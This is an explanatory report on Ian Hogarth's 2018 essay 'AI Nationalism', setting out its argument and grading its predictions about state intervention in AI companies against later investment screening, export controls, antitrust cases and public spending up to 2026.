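# Ian Hogarth's 2018 essay "AI Nationalism": its argument, its reception and how its predictions turned out

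## What the essay argued and predicted

*AI Nationalism* is an essay about how governments would react to progress in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data or practice instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, published it on 13 June 2018. He used the title to name a new kind of geopolitics, in which states treat AI as a source of national power and protect their own AI industry. Five years later, Hogarth became chair of the British government body that is now the AI Security Institute.

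Hogarth held no public office in 2018. He had studied engineering at Cambridge, specialising in machine learning, and had co-founded and run Songkick, a concert service. By then he was an angel investor in more than 30 startups, according to his biography in *State of AI* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2018), a survey of the field that came out two weeks after the essay. The essay grew out of nine months of talks to researchers, investors and politicians, and Hogarth said he got early feedback at a 2017 conference on machine learning at Ditchley, an English country house that hosts policy discussions. The investor Matt Clifford, whom Hogarth thanks, had discussed the idea in a newsletter before the essay came out. He greeted the essay in *Matt's Thoughts In Between* as "the next big idea in geopolitics".

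### From machine learning to an arms race

Hogarth began with what machine learning could already do. DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, had built AlphaGo, a program that learned from 30 million human moves and beat a world champion at the board game Go in March 2016. About 18 months later, AlphaZero, which learned only by playing against itself, beat AlphaGo and the best chess and shogi programs. Hogarth saw a "huge gulf" between this and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level abilities across all kinds of tasks. His argument rested on the breadth of machine learning. He reasoned that a method that carries over from one task to the next will eventually reach every sector, and he called such technology "omni-use", a term he borrowed from Jack Clark, then at the AI laboratory OpenAI.

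Hogarth argued that AI would unsettle states in three ways. It would create vast businesses and destroy millions of jobs, so the country that invested most effectively might become the richest. It would also make possible new kinds of cyberattack and autonomous weapons, which might give military supremacy to the country that invested earliest. Finally, more general AI would eventually speed up science. He thought this might be the most destabilising effect, and gave the example of a state whose lead in AI lets it build the first viable fusion reactor.

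Hogarth argued that governments were unlikely to stay out of AI, citing nuclear technology and oil, where states became leading actors fairly quickly and have remained so. He saw a difference in AI, where companies held the expertise. Seven of them (Google, Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu) were ahead of any state, and their interests could differ from a government's. More than 4,000 Google employees had just protested against the company's work for the Pentagon, and Google had decided not to renew the contract.

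All seven companies had their headquarters in the United States or China. Hogarth used the term "domestic champion" for a company that leads the world commercially in AI and has its headquarters in a given country, and he worried about other countries mostly because they had none. The seven paid falling rates of tax, and paid even less outside their home markets. He quoted Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist in Beijing and formerly of Google China, who expected that a country unable to tax the AI companies would have to bargain with the American or Chinese government and become an "economic dependent", taking welfare subsidies in return for letting the other country's companies go on profiting from its users. Hogarth thought this would amount to a new colonialism. He gave one early example, a small one, in which Zimbabwe agreed in March 2018 to send a database of its citizens' faces to CloudWalk,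 a startup in Guangzhou, in exchange for facial recognition technology. The label "AI client states" for such countries comes from Clifford's newsletter, not from the essay.

Once some governments act, others have a reason to follow, and Hogarth called this an arms race. The term was "primarily" a figure of speech for a competition in which the value of what a country builds depends partly on being ahead of its rivals. A smaller part of the competition, in autonomous weapons and cyber capabilities, was a literal arms race. He was right to qualify the term. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that scholars tend not to class AI competition as a whole as an arms race, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon system. Many write "technology race" instead.

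Hogarth argued that states that fear falling behind in the race spend more on AI, which probably speeds up progress and raises the stakes again. He acknowledged that more money does not always bring more progress, but thought it prudent to assume that it would. He expected secrecy to intensify the race too. If laboratories stopped publishing important work to keep it from malicious actors, the largest companies and states would gain most.

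The weakest step in the argument is the middle one, from governments having reasons to compete to governments putting competition first. Hogarth himself cited evidence against it. Between 2016 and 2017, Chinese-backed investments in American startups had risen from 19 to 31 and American-backed investments in Chinese startups from 5 to 20, and a foreign company, Naspers, owned a third of Tencent. His only response was that he believed the economic and military shocks would be large enough to override such ties.

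### Nine things a state can do

The most concrete part of the essay is a list of actions a government can take to advance its interests in AI. Hogarth put them roughly in order of how often governments had taken them over the previous decade, most common first:

1. Fund machine learning research or academic institutions.
2. Help set standards and regulations that suit the state's own concerns and companies.
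3. Invest indirectly, by subsidising venture capital.
4. Invest directly in key companies.
5. Become a major customer of domestic champions.
6. Block foreign companies from acquiring domestic AI companies.
7. Block foreign investors from investing in them.
8. Block partnerships between them and foreign companies.
9. Nationalise key domestic AI companies.

Hogarth expected governments to turn much more often to the actions at "the bottom of the list" within a few years. He thought political leaders would start to ask, for example, whether to block, or even undo, acquisitions of important AI startups.

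Hogarth's forecast about "the bottom of the list" combined a safe prediction with a daring one. Predicting that governments would block acquisitions and investments was not very bold, since they had already begun to do so. The United States was making growing use of investment screening, the government review of foreign purchases of domestic companies. President Trump had used it in March 2018 to stop the $117 billion takeover of the chip company Qualcomm, and France had announced in January that foreign takeovers of AI companies would need government approval. The US government was also considering whether to block some business partnerships between American and Chinese companies. Predicting nationalisation, in which the state takes ownership of a private company, was bolder, because nothing in Hogarth's chronology of events from 2014 to 2018 comes close to it.

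The list does not include export controls, which are legal limits on selling goods or technology to other countries. Every item concerns who funds, buys from, owns or works with a state's own companies. The omission is odd given what Hogarth wrote about semiconductors. He called them arguably the weakest link in China's AI strategy. He noted that China was spending $260 billion a year on importing them and related products, more than it spent on oil, and he predicted that Taiwan and the Korean peninsula would become more fraught for American and Chinese foreign policy as a result. He came close to the idea that Washington might refuse to let China have the chips, but he did not raise it.

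### The British example

Hogarth wrote the essay partly because he thought the British government was getting its AI strategy wrong, and DeepMind was his main example. Google had bought the company for £400 million in 2014, after DeepMind's early success with programs that learned to play Atari games but before AlphaGo. He considered DeepMind arguably the most important AI laboratory in the world, so by allowing the sale, Britain had lost its best candidate for a domestic champion.

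Hogarth thought Google had been an excellent parent company for DeepMind, with money for computing and staff. To follow the same plan alone, DeepMind would have had to raise close to half a billion dollars between 2014 and 2018 with no revenue, which he called a tall order in the 2014 market. He still found it "hard to believe" that Britain would not be better off with an independent DeepMind. So he asked whether the government should have blocked the sale, and whether it should now reverse it by buying the company from Google. He wondered whether the price would be $5 billion, $10 billion or $50 billion, and suspected there was almost no price at which Google would sell DeepMind to a rival such as Amazon.

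These concessions weaken the case for blocking the sale. A veto in 2014 would have kept DeepMind British, but it might also have left Britain with a much smaller laboratory unless a second policy had supplied the missing half billion. Blocking acquisitions works only alongside direct investment, which is higher on Hogarth's list, and he never estimated their combined cost.

Hogarth was more persuasive on why British politicians would not ask the question. Conservative members of parliament responded to him by citing British Leyland, the car maker that the state took over in the 1970s and that became a standard example of failed intervention. Labour's leaders believed in state ownership, but of railways, water and energy. Brexit was also absorbing politicians' attention. Britain had other promising companies, including the chip designer Graphcore, the cybersecurity company Darktrace and the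 drug discovery company BenevolentAI. Hogarth wrote that, as things stood, the government would do nothing when Google, Amazon or Tencent made one of them a multi-billion-dollar offer.

### Seven hundred people

Hogarth thought a country of Britain's size could compete in AI, partly because governments could afford the computing. The leading companies were spending hundreds of millions on it, which Germany, Singapore, Canada or the UK could in theory match. The larger reason was talent. Hogarth guessed that perhaps 700 people in the world could contribute to the leading edge of AI research, that perhaps 70,000 could understand their work and help turn it into products, and that 7 billion would feel the effects. He compared the 700 to the handful of physicists, such as Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, who were capable of designing an atomic bomb. If AI worked the same way, a few hundred people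 in London or Toronto could matter more than a very large population elsewhere.

Hogarth gave no source for the 700, and it was probably low. His survey with Benaich reproduced estimates from Element AI, a Canadian company, of 22,000 researchers and engineers with doctorates and 5,000 "high-level" researchers worldwide. The second estimate is about seven times his, though it does not refute him because the categories differ. Hogarth also allowed for the opposite possibility, that AI needed many competent engineers and mathematicians rather than a Fermi. In that case, the advantage would pass to the United States and China.

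Hogarth thought states might commit to AI as abruptly as the US government had committed to building the atomic bomb. The government ignored Szilard at first, and in 1941 it employed nobody on the Manhattan Project. Within three years it had spent $25 billion (in 2016 dollars) and employed over 100,000 people. Britain had promised roughly £500 million of public money for AI over several years, and Hogarth asked what would happen if it spent closer to its annual defence budget of £45 billion. If states acted on that scale, he thought, investment in AI could reach 10 to 100 times its 2018 level.

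These two uses of the same history lead to opposite conclusions. Small countries have a chance if progress depends on a tiny pool of experts, but not if it takes 100,000 workers and as much industrial capacity as the whole American car industry. Hogarth expected an effort on the larger scale if governments became serious.

### What Hogarth wanted

Hogarth distinguished predicting these developments from welcoming them, and called nationalism "a dangerous path". To explain what he could support, he used George Orwell's 1945 distinction between patriotism and nationalism. Orwell described patriotism as devotion to a place and a way of life, with no wish to force them on anyone else, and as defensive by nature. He considered nationalism inseparable from the desire for power, with the nationalist seeking ever more of it for the nation.

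Hogarth called the defensive form "AI Patriotism" and thought it would probably be good for smaller countries in the short term. He argued that Britain, Canada, Singapore and South Korea should invest in and protect their AI companies to have "a credible seat at the table" when the world settles how to govern AI. In the long term he wanted AI to be a global public good, like GPS, internet protocols or the English language. A non-profit world organisation, similar to a cross between Wikipedia and the United Nations, would look after it. He saw OpenAI, then a non-profit, as a step in that direction, but thought it naive to expect the world to get there in one step.

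Orwell's distinction concerns motives, but a government's rivals see only its actions. A British veto on a Chinese purchase would look the same to Chinese officials whether the minister who signed it was a patriot or a nationalist. Hogarth also asserted, without much argument, that strengthening small countries now would make AI more likely to become a global public good later. That outcome could instead become less likely, because each protected company might oppose sharing.

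For the nationalist years, Hogarth wanted a counterweight, "something analogous to The Baruch Plan", led by organisations like DeepMind and OpenAI. He said he would write more about it soon, but the essay gave no further details. In *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch (1946) presented the American proposal for controlling atomic energy to a United Nations commission. An international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could endanger world security, and would license and inspect all the others. It would also do its own research, because Baruch believed that only a body at the front of the field could recognise misuse. Violators would face punishment that no great power could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the controls were working.

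Five days after the speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with a ban on the weapons first and talks on controls afterwards, and he refused to give up the veto. Neither side moved for six months, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, an official American history. The commission backed the plan by ten votes to none on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept it from going further. Better drafting might not have saved the plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on his papers. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb.

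Hogarth did not mention that the plan failed, though its failure bears on his proposal. Hatz reports that researchers who study the plan with AI in mind mostly draw warnings from it, including that rivals will not see a scheme as fair if it locks in one country's lead. A plan led by DeepMind and OpenAI would have immediately invited that objection from China, since Google owned DeepMind and OpenAI was in San Francisco.

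### The predictions and how to test them

Hogarth's predictions are hard to get wrong because he attached no probabilities and almost no dates to them. The forecast about the list of state actions covers "the next few years", a prediction about American antitrust policy holds "for now", and the rest are open-ended.

The survey that Hogarth produced with Benaich that same month ended with eight predictions that had a 12-month deadline, three of which were close to the essay. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), the survey's running scorecard, lists two of those three as misses. One was that a government in the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, would block an American or Chinese technology company from buying a leading machine learning company. The other was that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war.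 The third prediction, that a major research institution would "go dark" for geopolitical reasons, counted as a hit because of OpenAI's caution over its language model GPT-2 and a non-disclosure policy at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. That was generous, because OpenAI's stated worry was misuse, not geopolitics.

In a separate audit of its record, the State of AI Report (2026) attributes such misses more to timing than to direction, and notes that chips were at the centre of American export controls by 2022. Its grading rules are a reasonable model. A forecast needs a named event, a threshold and a deadline, and is graded "partial" if the direction was right but a specific condition failed. A one-year deadline is too strict for an essay about geopolitics. In the tests below, "the next few years" means five years, ending in June 2023, and the open-ended predictions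 are judged as of December 2026.

| Prediction | Held if | Partly held if | Failed if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments block more foreign takeovers, investments and partnerships involving their AI companies | By June 2023 several governments, not only the American and Chinese, do this more often than before the essay | They pass new powers but seldom use them on AI companies, or start only after June 2023 | There is no increase |
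| Governments nationalise key AI companies | A state takes ownership of a leading one by June 2023 | A state does so later, or takes a minority shareholding or legal control of major decisions | Neither happens |
| Political leaders question whether to block or reverse sales of AI startups | Ministers formally review such a sale, with power to stop or undo it | Only opposition politicians and commentators raise the matter | It never becomes a political question |
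| AI becomes the most important area of government policy | Leaders of several large states put it above defence, health and the wider economy, in budgets as well as speeches | It becomes one of a few top priorities | It remains a matter for technology ministries |
| No American antitrust action against Google and Amazon, because Washington worries more about China | The federal government sues neither | It sues only one, or drops its cases for fear of helping China | It sues both and presses on |
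| Taiwan and Korea become more fraught for the US and China because of chips | Either power writes Taiwanese or Korean chipmaking into its trade or security measures | Tension rises for other reasons | Tension does not rise |
| Certain key research stops appearing in public, to keep it from malicious actors | Leading laboratories withhold important methods mainly on security grounds | They withhold them mainly for commercial reasons | They go on publishing |
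| State spending grows enormously and could lift total AI investment 10 to 100 times | Total investment rises at least tenfold and states supply a large share | It rises tenfold but companies supply nearly all of it | It rises less than tenfold |
| Countries without domestic champions become dependent on the US or China (Lee's forecast, which Hogarth took up) | Such countries accept political terms in return for AI | They rely on American or Chinese AI without such terms | They have workable alternatives |
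| The race speeds up AI progress | Progress quickens, and evidence traces part of the gain to state money or rivalry | Progress quickens, but other causes explain it | Progress does not quicken |

Some of these predictions may prove impossible to judge, and should be labelled that way if the deciding evidence is secret or no observation could settle them. A count of withheld papers misses any research that a laboratory never mentions. The antitrust prediction includes a motive, and officials rarely write down that they spared a company because of China. It is harder still to judge whether rivalry between states sped AI up, since nobody can observe the same decade without the rivalry. Hogarth's longest-range forecast, that a period of AI nationalism will come before one in which the world treats AI as a public good, has no end date, so continued rivalry in 2026 or even 2050 would not disprove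 it.

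## What governments did to AI companies after 2018

After 2018 governments quickly gave themselves powers to block foreign deals in AI but seldom blocked any. In 2019 the European Union adopted a screening regulation that lists AI among the technologies to examine, although member states still make the decisions. Germany added AI companies to its mandatory reviews in 2021, and Britain passed the National Security and Investment Act the same year.

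### The British screening law

Britain had little to work with before the Act. Hossein Yassaie, a former head of the chip designer Imagination Technologies, told a parliamentary committee that the country's controls were "lax", according to ITPro's *Should we stop selling the crown jewels of tech?*

Since January 2022, any buyer, British or foreign, who wants more than 25% of a company in one of 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, has had to notify the UK government and wait for clearance. According to White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026), officials have 30 working days to clear the deal or "call it in" for a detailed review, which lasts another 30 working days and can run for 45 more, or longer if the buyer agrees. The government can then clear the deal, attach conditions or prohibit it. It can also call in deals that nobody notified, for up to five years after completion, and unwind them. Completing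 a notifiable deal without approval makes it void and risks a fine of up to £10 million or 5% of turnover, though the government has never imposed one.

In the year to March 2026 the UK government received 1,324 notifications, called in 60 deals for review and issued nine binding final orders. Eight of the orders set conditions and one blocked a deal, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom government publishes the fifth annual report* (2026) puts AI's share of the call-ins at 7%, or about four deals, and does not list AI among the sectors of the nine final orders. The blocked deal was a joint venture in graphene, a form of carbon, between the British company Versarien and a Chinese partner.

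The year before, AI had a larger share, with about 12 of the 56 call-ins (21%). The UK Cabinet Office's *National Security and Investment Act 2021 Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) records final orders that year in every mandatory sector except synthetic biology and transport, so at least one involved AI. AI also featured in about ten (29%) of the 35 reviews that ended without an order, so most of the AI deals that officials examined closely seem to have gone ahead.

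Paul Weiss' *UK National Security and Investment Act 2025/26 Annual Report Published* (2026) counts 45 final orders since the Act took effect, seven of which blocked or reversed a transaction. The one closest to AI came in July 2022, when the government stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing. The other six concerned chips, chip-design software, a broadband network and a graphene venture.

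Even the call-in figures probably overstate the government's interest in AI, because the legal definition of the sector is broad. According to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026), the government plans to exclude businesses that only use off-the-shelf AI tools and to concentrate on companies that develop or modify advanced AI.

However, the figures miss deals that the law discouraged. The UK government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022) explains that the government must publish a notice of every final order but has no duty to publish anything about a deal before then. Four buyers withdrew after a call-in in 2025-26, and nobody can count those who never made an offer. Chinese buyers have the most reason to stay away, since they accounted for 2% of accepted notifications that year but 30% of call-ins. Their share of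 call-ins had been 41% two years earlier, and Baker McKenzie suggest that the fall may reflect declining interest in British deals rather than a more lenient government. The reasons for the decisions are also mostly hidden. Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026) criticises the annual report for omitting which security concerns led to particular call-ins.

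### Arm and Manus

The largest deal to fail in these years was Nvidia's $40 billion offer for Arm, the Cambridge company whose chip designs are in nearly all smartphones. Nvidia, the American company that makes most of the chips used to train AI, agreed in September 2020 to buy Arm from the Japanese group SoftBank, which had owned it since 2016. British ministers opened a national security review in April 2021 under an older merger law, and in November they ordered an in-depth investigation on security and competition grounds. The European Commission was also investigating, and in December the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to stop the deal. The companies gave up in February 2022. SoftBank listed Arm in New York the following year and kept about 90% of the shares.

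No government prohibited Nvidia's purchase of Arm, and the FTC was trying to stop an American company from acquiring a foreign one, so the case is weak support for Hogarth's forecast. The FTC objected that Nvidia could use Arm's designs to hold back rival chipmakers, which is an ordinary competition law concern. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Uphold digital sovereignty, avert digital autarky* calls Britain's national security ground for intervening "plausible but suboptimal" and argues for cautiously extending the law so that Britain could openly protect strategic industries such as AI. It also warns that if Arm had an American owner, new US sanctions could harm British competitiveness.

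China's treatment of Manus fits the forecast much better. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, such as coding an app or doing market research. It began in Beijing. After the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in 2025, Manus closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore, which let it avoid American limits on investing in Chinese AI companies, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). In December 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced it was buying Manus for more than $2 billion.

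The Chinese government opened a review of Meta's acquisition of Manus in January 2026. On 27 April its main planning agency prohibited the deal in a single line, without giving reasons, and told the parties to withdraw. *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (Chan, Leung and Chan, 2026) noted that the deal had apparently already closed, since Manus's website described the company as part of Meta. Meta said that the purchase "complied fully with applicable law", but it obeyed the order and by June had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). In October Manus's parent company, independent again, raised more than $500 million from investors led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital and including Tencent (AsiaOne, *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit*, 2026).

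Hogarth had wondered about Britain undoing the sale of DeepMind to Google. China undid Meta's purchase of Manus within months, at no cost to the treasury, although Manus had its headquarters in another country. The motive is less in doubt than with Arm. The order gave no reasons, but the agency had opened its review over data transfers and foreign ownership, and had said in April that it would examine foreign investment in Chinese AI companies more closely, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*.

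The Manus case came almost three years after the June 2023 deadline. By the deadline, several governments had new powers and had used them on chips and other technology, but hardly at all on AI companies, so the forecast about blocked deals was partly right. The narrower forecast, that political leaders would begin to question such sales, was fully right. By 2021, British ministers had formally reviewed the Arm deal and had the power to stop it.

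### Investments and partnerships

The United States had been screening foreign takeovers for decades through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments. In August 2018, two months after the essay, Congress extended the committee's powers beyond deals that give a foreigner control of a company to cover some minority investments, including those in businesses with critical technology or sensitive personal data. In its best-known order from this period, the committee made the Chinese gaming company Kunlun sell the dating app Grindr over concerns about users' data. A clearer AI case involved Rain, a Californian startup designing AI chips. Bloomberg reported in November 2023 that the committee had made Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by the oil company Saudi Aramco, sell its shares in Rain. The committee's proceedings are confidential,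 so there may be other AI cases.

Washington then went beyond Hogarth's list, which covers foreign investment coming in but not domestic investment going out. Since January 2025 a Treasury rule has barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop AI systems for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or any system trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, roughly the scale of the largest models of 2023. Investors must report deals involving smaller systems, down to 10²³ operations. Congress wrote restrictions on outward investment into law in December 2025. These restrictions target the kind of American-backed deals in Chinese startups that Hogarth had cited as evidence against his own thesis. Manus moved to Singapore to keep its American investors, and China then stopped it from coming under American ownership.

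The United States has restricted partnerships mainly through the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. The Commerce Department added the Chinese AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek in October 2019, and CloudWalk, the company in Hogarth's Zimbabwe example, in 2020. The department said it listed them for their part in the surveillance of Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang, so these cases count only partly as protection of an American industry. The government has also shaped partnerships without blocking them. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, in April 2024, after talks in which American officials pressed G42 to remove Chinese equipment.

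### The tool missing from the list

Hogarth's essay left out the strongest measure any government took, which was to restrict chip sales to China. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department required a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it generally refused to grant one. The rule set limits on a chip's computing speed and on how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that computed as fast but exchanged data more slowly. A year later the department dropped the limit on data exchange and tightened the one on computing speed, so that the rule covered those versions too.

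Since 2025 the policy has been less consistent. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 rule, but it allowed them again that summer in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider such sales case by case. Meanwhile, Chinese officials discouraged their own companies from buying Nvidia's chips.

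Export controls do not fit easily with Hogarth's theory that states protect their domestic champions. Nvidia opposed the controls, and the H20 ban alone cost it $4.5 billion in written-off inventory and commitments in one quarter. The American government was willing to hurt its most valuable AI company to slow a rival country. This policy is closer to the nationalism Orwell described than to anything on the list of nine actions, most of which help or keep a company.

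Hogarth correctly predicted the effect on Taiwan and Korea. The United States claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology. In 2020 it used this claim to stop TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, from supplying the Chinese company Huawei. In December 2024 it restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips made mainly by the Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung.

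### What became of the British companies

Hogarth named Prowler, which used machine learning for decision making, and Ocado, which automates warehouses, alongside Graphcore, Darktrace and BenevolentAI. He called them all "independent startups", although Ocado had been listed on the London Stock Exchange since 2010. Amazon, Google and Tencent, the bidders he had imagined, did not buy any of them.

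| Company | What happened | Owner | Did the state step in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prowler | Changed its name to Secondmind in 2020 and turned to software for car engineers | Private investors | No known foreign bid |
| Graphcore | Sold in July 2024 | SoftBank (Japan) | No published order |
| Ocado | Rumours of American bids in 2023 came to nothing | Public shareholders | No bid to review |
| Darktrace | Listed in London in 2021, sold in October 2024 for about $5.3 billion | Thoma Bravo (US private equity) | No published order |
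| BenevolentAI | Listed in Amsterdam in 2022, left the exchange in 2025 | Osaka Holdings (private, Luxembourg) | No published order |
| DeepMind | Merged with the Google Brain laboratory in April 2023 | Alphabet, Google's parent company | No |

Hogarth said the UK government would do "nothing" about a foreign bid, and in public it did nothing even after it had the power to act. It may have asked questions in private about the sale of Graphcore or Darktrace, but it published no order against either.

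A veto might not have helped in Graphcore's case, because without a buyer the company would have needed another source of money. Investors had put about $700 million into it and valued it at $2.8 billion in 2020. In 2022 it had revenue of $2.7 million and lost more than $200 million, and SoftBank later bought it for a reported $600 million or so. The state could have been a customer, an option higher on Hogarth's list. In 2023 Graphcore's chief executive asked the government to spend a share of its planned supercomputer budget on British chips, but the government's largest AI supercomputer uses Nvidia chips. American export controls also hurt Graphcore, which stopped selling in China in late 2023.

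The 2021 Act does not cover DeepMind's sale to Google because it applies only to deals completed since 12 November 2020. Politicians barely noticed the sale at the time. AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024) cites a mention in Parliament, which came during a general House of Lords debate on research funding several months after the purchase was final. No British government has tried to buy the company back. DeepMind itself sought more independence within Google, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that the talks had failed.

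### Ownership and control

No state has nationalised a leading AI company since the essay was published in 2018. Hogarth's boldest prediction therefore failed in its strict form, though governments have taken shares and claimed other kinds of control.

Hogarth mentioned talk of the Chinese government taking 1% "special management shares" in technology companies, and this did happen. In April 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and one of China's leading AI developers, and received one of three board seats. State-backed investors later took similar shares in subsidiaries of Alibaba. The ByteDance stake gives the state more influence than 1% normally would, because it comes with a board vote and the government has many other ways to press its demands. The purchase, made before June 2023, is the best evidence that the nationalisation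 forecast partly held.

The American government's stake in Intel is far larger but gives it less control. In August 2025 it took 9.9% of the chipmaker for $8.9 billion, using money it had already awarded Intel in grants or contracts but not yet paid. The government has no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Intel was also behind in AI chips, so the deal looks more like the rescue of a struggling manufacturer than a government taking control of a leading AI company.

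In its dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the Pentagon sought control over the company without taking shares in it. Anthropic had a defence contract worth up to $200 million and refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that it allow all lawful uses. The Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production. When Anthropic still refused, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products and Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California suspended the measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a parallel designation.

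Hogarth had listed becoming a major customer as a way a state could support its champions, but the Pentagon used its position as a customer to punish Anthropic. The Pentagon's threat to compel the company came closer to nationalisation than the Intel purchase did, but the department did not carry it out.

A milder case followed in December 2026. *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research after the two companies told the government of weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings but did not announce a pause. The agency had to ask, which suggests that the government had little formal control over what the companies studied.

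*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three proposals in Congress: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies. None had become law by early December. The power to refuse a release would give the state a say in a company's most important decision. Its purpose would be safety, however, and it would restrain America's own national champions.

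### The antitrust cases

Hogarth wrongly predicted that American antitrust action against Google and Amazon "will not materialise". He supported this by quoting notes prepared by Mark Zuckerberg for a Senate hearing, with the warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, 28 months after the essay, and over its advertising technology in January 2023. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that it had done the same in two advertising markets. Three administrations, two of them Trump's, pursued antitrust cases against Google. The FTC and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023, and the court set the trial for February 2027.

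When the Justice Department asked Judge Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser, Google warned that the proposals would hold back American innovation during a race with China. In September 2025 Mehta refused to order the sale. He banned exclusive contracts for distributing Google's search engine and its Gemini AI app, and required Google to share some search data with competitors. He based the ruling mainly on legal grounds and on the new competition Google faced from AI chatbots. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

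## Money, computing power, talent and openness compared with the forecast

Investment in AI has risen more than tenfold, as Hogarth thought it could, but companies rather than states have supplied nearly all the money. He cited a McKinsey estimate that the largest technology companies had spent $20–30 billion on AI in 2016, and he thought states had spent a tenth as much or less. He expected governments to close that gap once they realised what was at stake.

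The forecasts that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have given investors for 2026 add up to $720–740 billion of capital spending, which goes on lasting assets such as data centres and chips (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). That is nearly three times the level of two years earlier (Chang, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, 2026). With a fifth company included, the total could reach $828 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, 2026).

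Dividing the four companies' total by McKinsey's figure gives a multiple of 24 to 37, but the two figures measure different things. The same four companies' capital spending in 2016, roughly $30 billion for all purposes, is a fairer baseline. Spending has grown about 24-fold from that level, or about 18-fold after inflation. Either way, the result falls in the lower part of Hogarth's range.

Public budgets are harder to add up. The largest is probably China's. Bank of America estimated that the Chinese government would invest up to $56 billion in AI infrastructure in 2025, more than twice what it expected the country's big internet companies to invest. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems in fiscal year 2026, most of it for drones.

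| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| $20–30 billion (2016) | Large technology companies' spending on AI research, deployment and acquisitions | Startups and governments |
| $720–740 billion (2026) | All capital spending by four American companies, including warehouses and ordinary cloud services | Researchers' pay, Chinese companies, and startups except where they rent the four companies' computers |
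| Up to $56 billion (2025) | A bank's estimate of Chinese government investment | Military research |
| $13.4 billion (fiscal 2026) | The Pentagon's request for AI and autonomy | Civilian agencies and secret programmes |

The two public spending figures total about $70 billion, roughly a tenth of what the four companies are spending, so the forecast about money partly held. It was more accurate for China, where the state seems to be the main investor, than for the United States, where the federal government has helped mostly through the tax system. A 2025 law lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment at once, which makes data centres cheaper to build, but companies still decide whether to build them.

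### What Britain spent

The British figures are not directly comparable because they cover different periods. The April 2018 plan contained about £600 million of new public money spread over several years, and Hogarth noted that the annual amount was unclear. The £45 billion he compared it with was one year's defence budget.

In June 2026 the government announced a £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan and £200 million to help organisations adopt AI, as Stan reported in *UK commits £1.3bn to AI hardware, skills, and justice reform* (2026). Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026) describes the £1.1 billion as support for the chip industry. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* describes a £1.1 billion "AI sovereignty plan", probably the same money, with £750 million of it for a national supercomputer and British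 chips. If the money is spent by 2030, when the supercomputer is due, the plan comes to perhaps £275 million a year.

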